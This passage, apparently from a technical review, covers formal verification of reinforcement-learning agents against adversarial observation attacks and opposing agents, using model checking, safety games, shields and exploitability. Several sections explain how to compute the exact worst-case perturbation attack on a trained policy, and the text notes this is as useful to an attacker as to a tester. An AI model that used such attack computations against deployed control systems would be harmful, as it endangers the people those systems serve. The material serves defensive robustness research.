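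Gross didn't attack this agent, but its reliance on one input suggests that input is an obvious target. The study also provides a crude limit on the damage. The lowest survival probability under any policy in the model is 0.633, and an agent acting on false observations still chooses among the same treatments, so no observation attack could reduce survival below that. This limit comes from the disease model and applies equally to an agent with no defense.

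### A Markov chain built from logged episodes

Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) also combined defenses with model checking in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, but built their chain from play against an opponent. Their agent crosses a 6 × 6 grid from one corner to the other while an adversary learns to collide with it. The agent loses 1 point per step and 100 for a collision, and gains 100 for reaching the goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

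They tried three defenses. One makes the agent take its second-best move if its preferred move would take it into the adversary. The other two add bonuses to the reward during training, one based on the agent's distance from the goal and the other on how often it had avoided collisions in each cell. After 2,000 training episodes, they ran another 100 episodes to construct the chain, then checked it with PRISM.

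| Defense | Collision rate | Probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0 |
| Second-best move | 0.00 | 0 |
| Bonus based on distance | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Bonus based on past collisions | 0.30 | 0 |

The second-best-move rule prevents every collision, but the agent avoids the adversary so persistently that it never reaches the goal. Its average reward of about −101 per episode shows that something is wrong, but the undefended agent's average is almost the same because wandering for 100 steps incurs the same penalty as one collision. Checking both the collision rate and the probability of reaching the goal distinguishes the two failures.

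Nouwou Mindom and colleagues overstate their results when they call them formal guarantees and say that they provide lower and upper bounds on the agent's safety. PRISM's calculations are exact for the chain it receives, but here the chain is partly an estimate. An event with a 2 percent chance per episode has a 13 percent chance of never occurring in 100 episodes. If a transition is missing from the chain for this reason, PRISM treats it as impossible.

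The chain also records only the agent's cell, not the adversary's. Whether a move is safe depends on both, so the chain averages over the adversary's positions, which may have distorted the results. With the distance bonus, the agent's average reward at the end of training was about 29. An episode can earn at most 91, and one that fails earns about −100, so the agent would have to reach the goal in roughly two-thirds of episodes to average 29. The chain gives a 10 percent probability of reaching the goal. The two figures are compatible only if the recorded reward includes the training bonus or the agent's behavior changed after training.

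More data would reduce the sampling error but still wouldn't cover other adversaries. Suppose a robot vacuum takes the stairs whenever another robot blocks the kitchen doorway, which happens on 10 of 100 logged evenings. Taking the stairs causes a fall 5 percent of the time, so a chain built from the log gives a 0.5 percent chance of a fall each evening. If a different adversary blocks the doorway every evening, the chance is 5 percent. The vacuum's policy is the same in both cases, but the chain's transition probabilities depend on how often the original robot blocked the doorway.

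A learning adversary has the same problem, because it may settle on a poor strategy, as some of the trained Go adversaries did. Its success during training doesn't show how well a better adversary could do. To cover other adversaries, the model would need to include both positions and leave the adversary's moves open. On this grid, there are 36 × 36 = 1,296 combinations of positions.

### Agents that act at random or take turns

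Many reinforcement learning algorithms train policies that choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the observation. Gross and colleagues handled such policies in 2023 by always following the most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead keep every action that has a positive probability. The probability of moving from s to s′ in the chain is then

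Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

For example, if the agent moves up with probability 0.3 and moving up leads to cell B with probability 0.2, this adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of reaching B.

If an agent samples its actions, checking only the most likely ones can give a very different result from checking all of them. In a simplified version of the game Crazy Climber, the probability of ever hitting an obstacle was 0 when the model included only the agent's most likely actions and 1 when it included them all. A small chance of a bad move can become a near certainty if the agent faces it repeatedly. Including every action increased the Markov chain from 8,192 to 40,960 states, and the time to build and check it from 2.5 to about 22 minutes. In two other games, the probability of success or collision was the same either way. A tester can't know in advance whether the results will differ,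 so if the deployed agent samples its actions, the check has to include that randomness.

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extended the method to agents that take turns and may have opposing goals. The state includes a number that shows whose turn it is, and the tool queries only that agent's policy, which avoids listing every joint action. In a simple game where each agent repeatedly chooses between two gambles, the method handled more than 100 agents, while checking the full model stopped at 23.

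This version could also measure an adversarial policy's success exactly, by fixing the adversary as one player and the victim as the other, but Gross tested only ordinary trained opponents, including two that fight a simplified Pokémon battle. A whole battle was too large to check within 24 hours. For an endgame in which each side had 5 hit points and no healing items, the method computed win probabilities of 0.34 for the first agent and 0.66 for the second. These figures apply only to that pair of policies, and a new opponent trained to exploit the second agent might win far more often.

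## Model checking an agent against every attack within a bound

A model checker can cover every attack within a bound at once if the model leaves the attacker's choices open. Gross, Simão and colleagues did this for single trained agents in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022). They found that an agent can seem unaffected by a standard attack even though another attack within the same budget makes it fail every time.

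### Leaving the attacker's choices open

The tool starts in the initial state, as it does for a fixed attack. But it now queries the policy on every observation the attacker could show there, and it keeps all the different actions that result:

Ω(s) = { π(ŝ) : ŝ ∈ B(s) }

Gross and colleagues call Ω a permissive policy. The tool adds every state these actions can lead to and repeats the procedure for each state. The result is an MDP in which the attacker chooses among the actions in Ω(s). Storm then computes Pmax and Pmin for the property.

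Observations that trigger the same action are interchangeable, which keeps the model small. For the robot vacuum at 23 percent charge with ε = 5 points, eleven possible readings reduce to two choices, the stairs and the kitchen. If only one action remains in every state the agent can reach, the MDP is the original Markov chain, and no allowed attack can change the probability of any event.

No attack within the bound can raise the probability above Pmax, and some attack reaches it because every action in Ω(s) has an observation that triggers it. Pmax is therefore the exact worst case for a memoryless, deterministic policy in a finite model. The calculation also gives the best attack, which is as useful to a real attacker who has the model as it is to a tester.

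Gross and colleagues call a policy (ε, α)-robust for a property if

|P* − P| ≤ α

where P is the property's probability without an attack, and P* is Pmax or Pmin, depending on whether the attacker wants to raise or lower it. This definition limits only the change. An agent that always crashes is perfectly robust by this standard, so a user also needs to look at Pmax itself.

They illustrate the check with a model that has five states, numbered 0 to 4, and three actions. Without an attack, the trained policy reaches state 2 with probability 0. With ε = 1, the attacker can show the policy the true state number or one of its neighbors. If the attacker shows 2 when the agent is in state 1, the policy takes the action it would take in state 2, which leads the agent to state 2 with certainty. Lying in this one state is enough to make Pmax equal 1, so the policy is not robust for any α below 1.

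### What the attacks missed

Gross and colleagues compared the exact worst case with two attacks. The first applies the fast gradient sign method to every feature, meaning every number in the agent's observation. The second is a targeted attack that alters a single feature. To choose that feature, they attacked each one separately in every state, used model checking to compute how much the probability of the failure changed, and picked the one with the largest change.

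The table gives the change in probability that each attack caused. "Done" is one of the features that the taxi agent observes.

| Failure | Feature checked | ε | Gradient attack, all features | Targeted attack, one feature | Exact worst case, one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives forever with a passenger | Done | 1 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Taxi drives forever without a passenger | Done | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
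| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Fuel | 2 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Agent hits an obstacle | Obstacle's position | 1 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Power grid blacks out | Non-renewable output | 1 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Stock trader goes bankrupt | Selling price | 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

The gradient attack had no effect on four of these failures, but their exact worst cases were 0.00, 0.44, 0.81 and 1.00. A tester who saw only the gradient attack's results could not have told them apart. Only the exact check shows that one of the attack's four zeros is a guarantee for the feature in question.

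The fuel result has a plausible explanation. The taxi must find and pick up the passenger before it can run out of fuel with the passenger aboard, and an attack that disrupts every decision can prevent the pickup. Gross and colleagues note that the targeted attack does better when the failure requires some correct decisions. But even the targeted attack changes the fuel reading wherever it can, in whichever direction raises the network's loss. The best attack can leave the reading alone in some states and raise or lower it in others.

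The gradient attack can change every feature by ε, while the exact check covers changes to only one, which is why the gradient attack slightly exceeds the "worst case" for the obstacle and the power grid. An attacker who can alter every feature can also alter just one, so the worst case over all features is at least as high as the worst case for one. The gradient attack therefore missed at least as much as the table suggests.

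Checking attacks on one feature also takes much less computation than checking attacks on several at once. With ε = 1 and a whole-number feature, the tool tries three observations in each state. If the attacker could alter ten such features at once, it would have to try 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The model would still have no more choices per state than the agent has actions, but the tool would have to query the network on every observation. The one-feature checks took between 2 and 65 seconds. They can run out of memory sooner than a check of a fixed attack, because an MDP with open choices usually has more states and transitions than a Markov chain.

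These budgets are large. The taxi's tank holds 10 units, so ε = 2 lets the attacker shift the fuel reading by up to a fifth of the tank's capacity. If "done" is a yes-or-no feature, as its name suggests, ε = 1 lets the attacker reverse it. An attack this strong may be realistic if someone has broken into the taxi's software, but a result at ε = 1 is little evidence of how the agent would handle sensor noise.

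Gross and colleagues then tried to repair the taxi agent by training it for another 5,000 episodes while attacking the "done" feature. The attack's impact on the first failure in the table fell from 0.19 to 0, but attacks on every other feature then had an impact of 1, the largest possible. Rechecking only the "done" feature would have missed this. The 0 may also understate the worst case for "done", because it comes from the targeted attack, which had found less than half of the worst case for that feature before the retraining.

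### Adding a denoiser to the check

The same method could check a reactive defense. If a denoiser d cleans each observation separately, the set of actions to keep open becomes

Ω_d(s) = { π(d(ŝ)) : ŝ ∈ B(s) }

Everything else stays the same. Comparing Pmax with and without the denoiser would show how much the denoiser improves the worst case. Pmin and Pmax would also include the case where the attacker does nothing, so mistakes on clean observations would count too. For a team of agents attacked separately, the open choices in each state are all combinations of the agents' possible actions. The factory has four machines with three actions each, so there are at most 3⁴ = 81 combinations per state.

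No published study appears to have run this check on a denoiser. Gross and colleagues left countermeasures to future work in 2022, and their 2023 study with denoisers used a single fixed gradient attack. More recently, in the study of platelet orders, Gross listed robustness to perturbed observations among COOL-MC's other capabilities but didn't test it. In the sepsis study, Gross suggests that such a check could reveal whether imprecise sensor readings lead to unsafe treatment, but didn't run it.

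An exact check also looks feasible for at least one defense with memory, the set-tracking defense that Venkatesh and colleagues tested on a 5 × 5 grid. The attacker there can shift the observed position by one square, so after each observation the set can contain only the nine or fewer squares within one step of the observed one. That allows at most 2⁹ = 512 sets for each of the 25 observations, and at most nine true positions for each set. The attacker's problem therefore has at most about 115,000 combinations of set, observation and true position, far fewer than the million states COOL-MC has handled elsewhere. Working backwards through the 1,000 steps of an episode would give each trained agent's exact worst-case return, which trained attackers can only approximate.

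### Where no memoryless defense can work

Some attacks defeat every memoryless defense, however well its designers train it. Gross and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from their definitions. Suppose the states are whole numbers and ε = 1. The attacker can change the state the agent observes by up to 1, so states 1 and 3 can both look like 2. A memoryless, deterministic defense always responds to 2 with the same action, whether it consists of a denoiser, a retrained policy or both. If the attacker shows 2 in both states, the agent must act the same way in both.

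If the agent has to turn left in state 1 and right in state 3, it will therefore go wrong in at least one of them. Choosing randomly helps only partly. The probabilities of turning left and right after seeing 2 add up to at most 1, so in one of the two states the agent has at most an even chance of acting correctly.

Overlap is harmless if one action is acceptable in every state that could have produced an observation. The agent in the five-state example has already failed if it is in state 2, so a defense can treat the observation 2 as 1. This prevents the attack unless the agent also visits state 3 and needs a different action there. A designer with a finite model can look for such conflicts before training a denoiser by listing the possible true states for each observation and checking whether they share an acceptable action.

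Memory can remove some of these conflicts, as it does in the defense designed by Sun and Zheng. But Venkatesh and colleagues found that the defense's set of possible states rarely narrows to one on their grid, so some ambiguity usually remains.

### Where rounding is enough

If the budget is small enough, a denoiser can undo every allowed attack. Suppose again that every feature is a whole number, but ε = 0.1. A true value of 4 can appear as anything from 3.9 to 4.1, and rounding turns all of these back into 4. A denoiser that rounds each feature therefore restores every observation exactly, so Ω_d(s) contains only π(s) and every probability is the same as without an attack.

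Rounding the observations would have restored the original results on all three benchmarks in the 2023 study, including the dining problem, where the learned denoiser failed. The study defines every state feature as a whole number, each agent observes a selection of these features, and the attack changes each number by at most 0.1. The study doesn't mention rounding, but it would have been a useful baseline, because matching it on the factory and the trains doesn't show that a neural network can do anything difficult. A simple detector would also work perfectly here, because any fractional reading must have been altered.

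Rounding works for any ε below 0.5. At 0.5, a reading of 1.5 could come from either 1 or 2. The tests at ε = 0.1 are therefore very different from those at ε = 1 or 2, even though both use whole-number states and the same kind of attack. A more informative test of a denoiser would use an ε large enough to make rounding fail, on a task where some defense can still succeed.

### Continuous states and policies that act at random

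The exact check has to list every state and observation, which is impossible if they are real numbers. It also assumes that the policy is deterministic. If the policy chooses at random, letting the attacker choose any action with a positive probability would be far too pessimistic, because the attacker could always pick an action that the policy takes only 1% of the time. In a finite model, the attacker can instead choose which observation the agent sees, and the action is then drawn from the policy's probabilities for that observation.

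*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) covers continuous states and random policies together, but without an attacker. Bacci and Parker divide the states into regions and compute a range for the probability of each action within each region. This gives an interval MDP, where transitions have ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones.

Suppose the vacuum chooses its route at random, and the probability that it takes the stairs is between 0.1 and 0.3 for every charge from 20 to 26 percent. A trip along the stairs causes a fall 5 percent of the time. Whatever the exact charge in this region, the chance of a fall that evening is at most 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. This bound assumes the worst charge in the region, so it may overstate the risk at the actual charge.

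To find the ranges, Bacci and Parker write the neural network as linear constraints, some on integer variables, and use a solver to find the smallest and largest value of each output. They also compute a region that contains every state the agent could reach next. If a region's range of action probabilities is too wide, they sample the policy at 1,000 points, look for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones, and split the region there. They prove that the highest failure probability in the interval MDP is at least as high as the true one.

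The bound can be much too high. In one benchmark, the agent has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The bound on the probability of failure was 0.63 with rectangular regions but 0 with octagonal ones, which proves that the same policy never fails within those 20 steps. For a cruise controller over 7 steps, the bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the shape of the regions and other settings. The tightest one took two and a half hours to compute. For an agent keeping a pendulum upright, the method reached only 6 steps within its three-hour limit. These short horizons are a serious limitation, because an attack can usually take longer than 6 or 7 steps to do its damage.

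Bacci and Parker leave errors in the agent's perception out of their model, but their method could include an attacker. When computing the range of action probabilities for a region, the solver would include every observation within ε of that region, while the environment would still move from the true region. The resulting bound would hold for every allowed attack, but it would be looser because the wider set of observations would widen the ranges. The constraints could also include a denoiser made of the same kinds of layers as the agent's network, though this would make the solver's problem larger.

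One way to get tighter bounds is to train the agent with verification in mind. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one such method, which updates the network on the entire set of allowed perturbations at each step instead of on a single attacked observation.

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, bound the total reward in continuous environments without building a finite model. They look for a function h that gives each state a number and satisfies, in every state before the end of the episode,

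reward now + expected value of h in the next state ≥ h(s)

This means h falls in each step, on average, by at most the reward the agent earns in that step. If an episode starts where h is 50 and always ends where h is at most 5, the agent must earn at least 45 on average. Reversing the inequality gives an upper bound. Zhi and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as h, check whether it satisfies the inequality everywhere, and retrain it on the counterexamples if it doesn't. They also require episodes to have a finite expected length.

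Their guarantee covers random noise but not attacks, because they draw each perturbation from a known distribution. A harmful observation that rarely occurs has little effect on the average, but an attacker would show it every time. To cover attacks, the inequality would have to hold for every perturbation up to ε, not just on average. This condition is stricter, so a suitable h would be harder to find.

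### How wrong an observation model can be

All of these checks fix a budget and compute how much damage an attacker could do within it. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) start from the damage a user will accept and compute how much error the agent can tolerate. They let every observation probability in a POMDP change by up to δ, and look for the largest δ at which the expected return stays above a chosen threshold. Unlike ε, which limits how far a reading can be from the truth, δ limits how much more or less often each reading can occur.

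Deviations can be sticky or non-sticky. A sticky deviation depends only on the state and the agent's action, and it stays the same throughout the run, like a badly calibrated sensor. A non-sticky deviation can also depend on everything that has happened so far, so it can exploit the agent's memory, which makes it the better model of a deliberate attacker.

The example is a rover that must decide whether to cross a sandy corridor. It can cross if the sand is large-grained and smooth, or small-grained and angular. Otherwise it gets stuck. The rover measures grain size first and texture second, and both measurements can be wrong. Suppose the sand is large-grained and angular, so the rover should stay out. It will enter anyway if it correctly measures the grains as large but then mistakes the texture for smooth, or if it mistakes the grains for small and then correctly measures the texture as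 angular.

A non-sticky attacker can therefore make the texture sensor wrong more often after a correct size measurement and less often after an incorrect one, while a sticky deviation has to use the same error rate in both cases. With δ = 0.1, the lowest expected return was 0.8466 for non-sticky deviations and 0.8521 for sticky ones. If the user accepts a 10 percent loss, the rover tolerates a δ of 0.1006 for non-sticky deviations and 0.1078 for sticky ones. Kraske and colleagues found the two answers similarly close in many other problems. The non-sticky answer is never higher, so it is safe to use if the user doesn't know which kind of deviation to expect.

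The non-sticky answer is also much easier to compute. Kraske and colleagues assume that the agent's memory has finitely many settings, and prove that the worst deviation needs to depend only on the current setting, not on the whole history. They pair each state with each memory setting and compute the lowest return over the allowed ranges of probabilities. A larger δ can only lower this return, so they find the largest acceptable δ by binary search.

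For non-sticky deviations, the time required grows polynomially with the size of the model. One problem with 1.5 million combined states took about half an hour. For sticky deviations, an unknown error rate must have the same value everywhere it appears, and no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. On a problem with 14 states, the sticky version ran out of memory, while the non-sticky version took about a hundredth of a second.

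The tolerances vary widely between tasks. In the Tiger problem, where the agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger, a δ of 0.0031 can reduce the return by 5 percent. In RockSample, where a rover decides which rocks are worth collecting, the same loss requires a δ of 0.14. Two policies can also perform equally well under the expected model but tolerate very different errors. Kraske and colleagues compared two policies for inspecting factory parts, one designed for a machine with 99 percent accuracy and the other for one with about 90 percent. Each passed about 1 faulty part in 100 on its own machine, but the second could tolerate measurements that were much less accurate before it passed too many faulty parts.

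A deviation can't make an observation possible if it has probability 0 in the original model. If that model has a perfect sensor, every false reading keeps probability 0, so the analysis finds nothing that could go wrong. To cover the attacks in B(s), a user would have to give every reading in B(s) a small positive probability in the original model. Setting δ = 1 and allowing non-sticky deviations would then let the attacker choose freely among those readings. In one version of RockSample, the loss at δ = 1 was 35 percent, so no false observation that the original model allows can cause that agent a larger loss.

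This suggests another way to check a reactive defense. If a denoiser has a small, finite memory and the set of possible observations is finite, the denoiser and the policy behind it together form the kind of agent that Kraske and colleagues analyze. They didn't test any denoisers, but their non-sticky method could compute the worst case for one, accounting for attacks that use early false readings to prepare for later ones.

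## Solving the game between defender and opponent

A bound on false observations doesn't limit an opponent that acts in the same environment as the agent, so a proof against such an opponent has to cover every move it could make. In a small model, a computer can determine exactly whether any safe defense exists and whether a particular trained defense is safe. The answers may differ, because training can miss a safe defense that exists.

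### Whether any defense can be safe

Suppose an opponent controls a second robot and wants to make the robot vacuum fall down the stairs. The two robots take turns, and the game has six positions.

| Position | Who moves | Possible next positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Vacuum | Landing, kitchen |
| Kitchen | Opponent | Dock, corner |
| Corner | Vacuum | Landing |
| Landing | Opponent | Hall, fall |
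| Dock | Vacuum | Dock |
| Fall | Nobody | Fall |

In the kitchen, the opponent can let the vacuum through to the dock or herd it into a corner whose only exit leads to the landing at the top of the stairs. On the landing, the opponent can push the vacuum down the stairs or let it return to the hall.

This is a safety game. The defender wins if play never reaches an unsafe position, however long the game lasts. To find out who wins, start with the unsafe positions and work backwards, adding every position from which the opponent can force a failure:

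- A position where the opponent moves joins the set if at least one move leads into the set.
- A position where the defender moves joins only if every move leads into the set.

The opponent's attractor is the set of positions from which the opponent can force a fall. It starts with the fall itself. The landing is added first, because the opponent can push the vacuum into a fall from there. The corner is next, because its only exit leads to the landing. The kitchen follows, because the opponent can force the vacuum from there into the corner. The hall is last, because both of its exits lead to positions already in the set, and from there the opponent can force a fall within four moves. The remaining positions, including the dock, are the defender's winning region.

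Exactly one side can win from each position. Inside the attractor, the opponent always has a move to a position that joined earlier, and every defender move also leads to one, so the opponent can force the fall. Outside the attractor, no opponent move leads in, and the defender always has a move that stays out, since otherwise the position would have joined. The defender can therefore stay out forever.

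A negative answer therefore proves that no defense works from that starting state. If the vacuum starts in the hall, no network, training method or memory can prevent the fall. Choosing moves at random can't either, because every move it might pick brings it closer to falling.

Now suppose the corner has a second exit, straight to the dock. The corner no longer joins the attractor, so neither do the kitchen and the hall. The vacuum now has a safe policy, which is to go through the kitchen and take the new exit if the opponent herds it into the corner. But a trained policy may still be unsafe. If the opponent always let the vacuum through during training, the vacuum never visited the corner, and its network may send it from there to the landing. Holding this policy fixed removes the vacuum's other moves from the graph, and a simple search then finds the path from the hall through the kitchen,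 corner and landing to the fall.

The winning region also provides a reactive defense called a shield, which is a table of the moves that keep the agent inside the region. The shield blocks any other move the policy picks. Here it would forbid the landing, both from the hall and from the corner. A shielded agent that starts in the winning region is safe in the model, no matter how badly its policy was trained.

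### Games with chance

In a stochastic game, a move can lead to several positions, each with a known probability. Suppose the corner again has only one exit, but a push on the landing makes the vacuum fall 5 percent of the time and otherwise sends it back to the hall. If the game never ends, the opponent can keep pushing until the vacuum falls, so the probability of a fall is 1.

Over a limited time, the vacuum's choices affect the probability of a fall. If it always goes straight to the landing, the opponent gets 50 pushes in 100 moves, and the probability of a fall is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If it always goes to the kitchen first, each round trip takes four moves instead of two, so the opponent gets 25 pushes. The probability is then about 72 percent, which is the lowest any strategy can guarantee.

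The logic rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards) can express such guarantees. It adds double angle brackets to PCTL, naming the players who work together while everyone else does whatever they like:

- `<<vacuum>> P<=0.75 [ F<=100 fall ]`: the vacuum has a strategy that keeps the probability of a fall within 100 moves at or below 0.75, whatever the opponent does.

This property holds, but it would fail with a limit of 0.7. PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM, checks such properties and can also produce the strategy. It computes the probability of a fall by working backwards from the end. At each position, it takes the lowest value among the available moves if the vacuum moves and the highest if the opponent moves, and it averages over random outcomes.

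Real agents often act at the same time. In a concurrent stochastic game, each player chooses an action without knowing the others' choices. The best strategy may then have to be random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

All of these calculations need the transition probabilities, which are often only estimates. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) allows each probability to lie anywhere in an interval and adds a player called nature, who picks the probabilities. When the defender and opponent have opposite goals, nature picks the probabilities that are worst for the defender, and the problem reduces to an ordinary two-player game in which nature and the opponent act as one player. If the probability that a push causes a fall is known only to be between 3 and 7 percent, nature picks 7 percent, and the vacuum's lowest guaranteed risk over 100 moves rises from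 about 72 to 84 percent.

He and Parker added the method to PRISM-games, where checking games with opposite goals took about as much work as it does with exact probabilities. The method assumes that the probabilities for each state and combination of actions can vary independently of the others. If the true probabilities are linked, for example because the same slippery floor covers two rooms, the result may be too pessimistic, but the guarantee still holds. Every interval must also have a lower end above 0 unless the event is impossible, so a user can't enter "between 0 and 1 percent" for an event that might never happen.

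Games are harder to analyze when the players' goals differ but are not opposite. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Strategies that form an equilibrium for one choice of probabilities may not do so for another, so there may be no equilibrium that holds across all the intervals.

### Safe networks with few clean hosts

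A safety proof covers only the specified property. In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) show how much such a proof can leave out. They solved a safety game for a small computer network, then trained an attacker and a defender against each other inside the winning region.

The network has five hosts: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Each host is clean, compromised, detected (compromised with the defender's knowledge), isolated or destroyed. The attacker can spread along the network's links and can make at most two attempts to destroy hosts it has compromised. The defender can monitor, isolate, reconnect or repair one host at a time. It must keep at least three hosts in operation and never let the database and the backup server both be compromised, detected or destroyed at the same time.

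The game has 150,000 positions, counting whose turn it is, the state of the requirements and the attempts already used. In the reference network, 100,000 of these already violate a requirement. Working backwards from them adds another 26,270 losing positions in four rounds. The remaining 23,730 positions form the defender's winning region, which includes the starting position, so a safe defense exists.

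Hsain and Almuhammadi also tried four changes, and a safe defense exists in every case. The last column of the table gives the average share of hosts that stayed clean when the trained attacker and defender played each other.

| Configuration | Positions in winning region | Hosts kept clean |
|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 23,730 | 53.9% |
| Many more links between hosts | 23,310 | 22.7% |
| Unlimited destroying | 20,526 | 47.5% |
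| Only two hosts must stay in operation | 33,966 | 77.9% |
| One link removed | 23,858 | 80.7% |

The winning regions of the network with many more links and the network with a link removed differ by only 548 positions, and two other measures of their structure are also nearly the same. Yet 22.7 percent of hosts stay clean in the first network, compared with 80.7 percent in the second. The removed link was a forgotten VPN connection that let the attacker go straight from the gateway to the workstation.

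The gap is possible because neither requirement involves clean hosts. Once the attacker has used up its attempts at destruction, the defender could meet both requirements without a single clean host by isolating the database and the backup and leaving the other three hosts compromised forever. Extra links let the attacker spread faster, but they barely affect whether the defender can stay safe, because they don't take away any of its responses.

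The proof shows that a safe defense exists, but the shares of clean hosts were measured in experiments, as averages over the last 200 of 3,000 episodes in ten training runs per configuration. The attacker and defender learned by Q-learning from the hosts' statuses, without observing how many destroy attempts were left. A better attacker could use that number to plan and might do more damage.

Such measurements can easily mislead if training stops too early. The unlimited attacker can do everything the limited one can, but it did less damage for more than half of the training and overtook the limited attacker only around episode 1,769. It spent many of its exploratory moves on destroying hosts, which can't reduce the number of clean ones because only compromised or detected hosts can be destroyed. After 1,000 episodes, the more powerful attacker would have seemed less dangerous. With so few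 positions, it should be feasible to solve the game directly for the share of clean hosts, which would avoid this problem.

The proofs also assume that each action has only one possible outcome, that the players take turns and that both observe the whole state. The last assumption is the least realistic. A compromised host is by definition one that the defender doesn't know about, but the game lets the defender respond to it. In a sample game in the paper, the attacker compromises the database and the defender isolates it on the next move, without having monitored it. A real defender would have to monitor hosts first, and might have no safe strategy in the same network. If the defender has no safe strategy even in the game, a real defender has none either, because having less information can't help.

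Larger networks quickly become too big to list. With the same requirements, ten hosts would give about 470 million positions.

### How much budget the defenders need

A safety game can also show how many resources a defense needs. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a model checker for a logic that, like rPATL, describes what a group of players can achieve, but without probabilities. The checker handles large models by storing sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing each state. In one test, it checked models with over a million states in less than an hour.

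Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli's example has five servers, one attacker and two defenders who share a budget, and each defensive action uses up part of it. The attacker scans a server, breaks in and then tries to gain administrator access. They searched for the smallest budget that lets the defenders guarantee a good outcome after 10 steps.

The budget the defenders need depends on how they react to warning signs. Each defender assigns every server a suspicion level, which determines the actions the defender may take there. The defenders needed a budget of 10 when they set this level in proportion to the danger of the signs they had found, and 12 when they moved to the highest level at the first critical sign. They needed 14 under two other rules.

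These budgets guarantee less than the paper's description suggests. The paper describes the goal as no server remaining compromised, but the formula covers only server 1. The formula also requires that server 1 eventually becomes and stays uncompromised, which in a game of fixed length means only that it is uncompromised at the end. The scenario is about stolen data, but the formula would still hold if an attacker copied the data in step 5 and lost access by step 10.

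The suspicion levels are a substitute for hidden information. If players remember the past but observe only part of the state, no algorithm can check every property in this logic. Restricting the defenders' actions according to what they have observed avoids this problem. However, the defenders can still use the full state to choose among their allowed actions, so real defenders might need a larger budget.

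### The best response to a trained policy

Finding that a safe defense exists doesn't show whether a trained agent has learned one. To find out, an evaluator can fix the agent's policy and solve the resulting MDP for the opponent's exact best response.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the value of the game under perfect play is 0. A player trained against "always rock" learns to play paper and wins every game against that attack. The best response to this player is scissors, which wins every game, so the player's exploitability is 1, the highest possible. A player who picks paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25 points per game to scissors. Only a player who picks all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

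When players have hidden information, the opponent has to choose its actions based on its information state, which is everything it has seen and done so far. Even a simple game can have millions of information states. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) made the calculation practical for five such games. One is Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves, all on 3 × 3 boards.

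The games have between 6 and 27 million information states, and each of the board games has at least 19 billion full states. Rudolph and colleagues store each policy in a form about 1,000 times smaller than the full tree of possible games. To find the opponent's best response to a fixed policy, they first compute what each line of play would earn the opponent, then work backwards through the opponent's information states, choosing the best action in each. This takes between 11 and 47 seconds. OpenSpiel, the standard software for such games, ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 GB.

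They trained agents with seven algorithms in about 7,000 runs and computed the exact exploitability of the final policies. They measured exploitability as the average score of a best response that goes first in half its games, because going first can be a large advantage. For example, in the basic version of hidden tic-tac-toe, perfect play earns the first player about 0.67 points per game.

Three general-purpose training methods, including PPO, produced the least exploitable agents. Three algorithms based on game-solving methods with convergence proofs did no better and were often far worse. The better agents could still be beaten. In a check against earlier work, agents trained with one of the three best methods had an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in a version of hidden Hex. An opponent who won 60 percent of games and lost 40 percent would score 0.20.

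The results depended heavily on a setting that rewards the agent for acting more randomly. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, while the defaults in seven popular libraries are 0.01 or lower. Someone who used the defaults might have wrongly concluded that PPO was unsuitable for these games. The ranking of the algorithms is less certain than the exploitability of each agent, because four of the five games are similar and early tests suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving with more training.

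The study also shows that a convergence proof can be a poor guide to results after a finite amount of training. In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to the average of all the earlier ones, and the exploitability of the average provably approaches 0. But after 512 rounds on one version of hidden tic-tac-toe, its exploitability was still 0.287, while another solver's was 0.0004.

An exact best response is out of reach for Go, so the adversaries trained against KataGo give only a lower bound on its exploitability.

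### PATROL

McMahan and colleagues point out that nearly every defense targets one known attack. Two papers from 2023 instead present training methods that aim to make the agent's worst-case performance as good as possible, with theorems about what the training produces.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, call their method the first provable defense against adversarial policies. It trains several policies for each side. In each round, every policy trains with PPO against the strongest opponent among the current policies on the other side. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game with opposite goals satisfies

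V(π₁′, π₂) ≤ V(π₁, π₂) ≤ V(π₁, π₂′)

for every alternative policy π₁′ and π₂′, where V is the first player's expected return. The second inequality is the robustness guarantee, because it means that no opponent can push π₁ below V(π₁, π₂).

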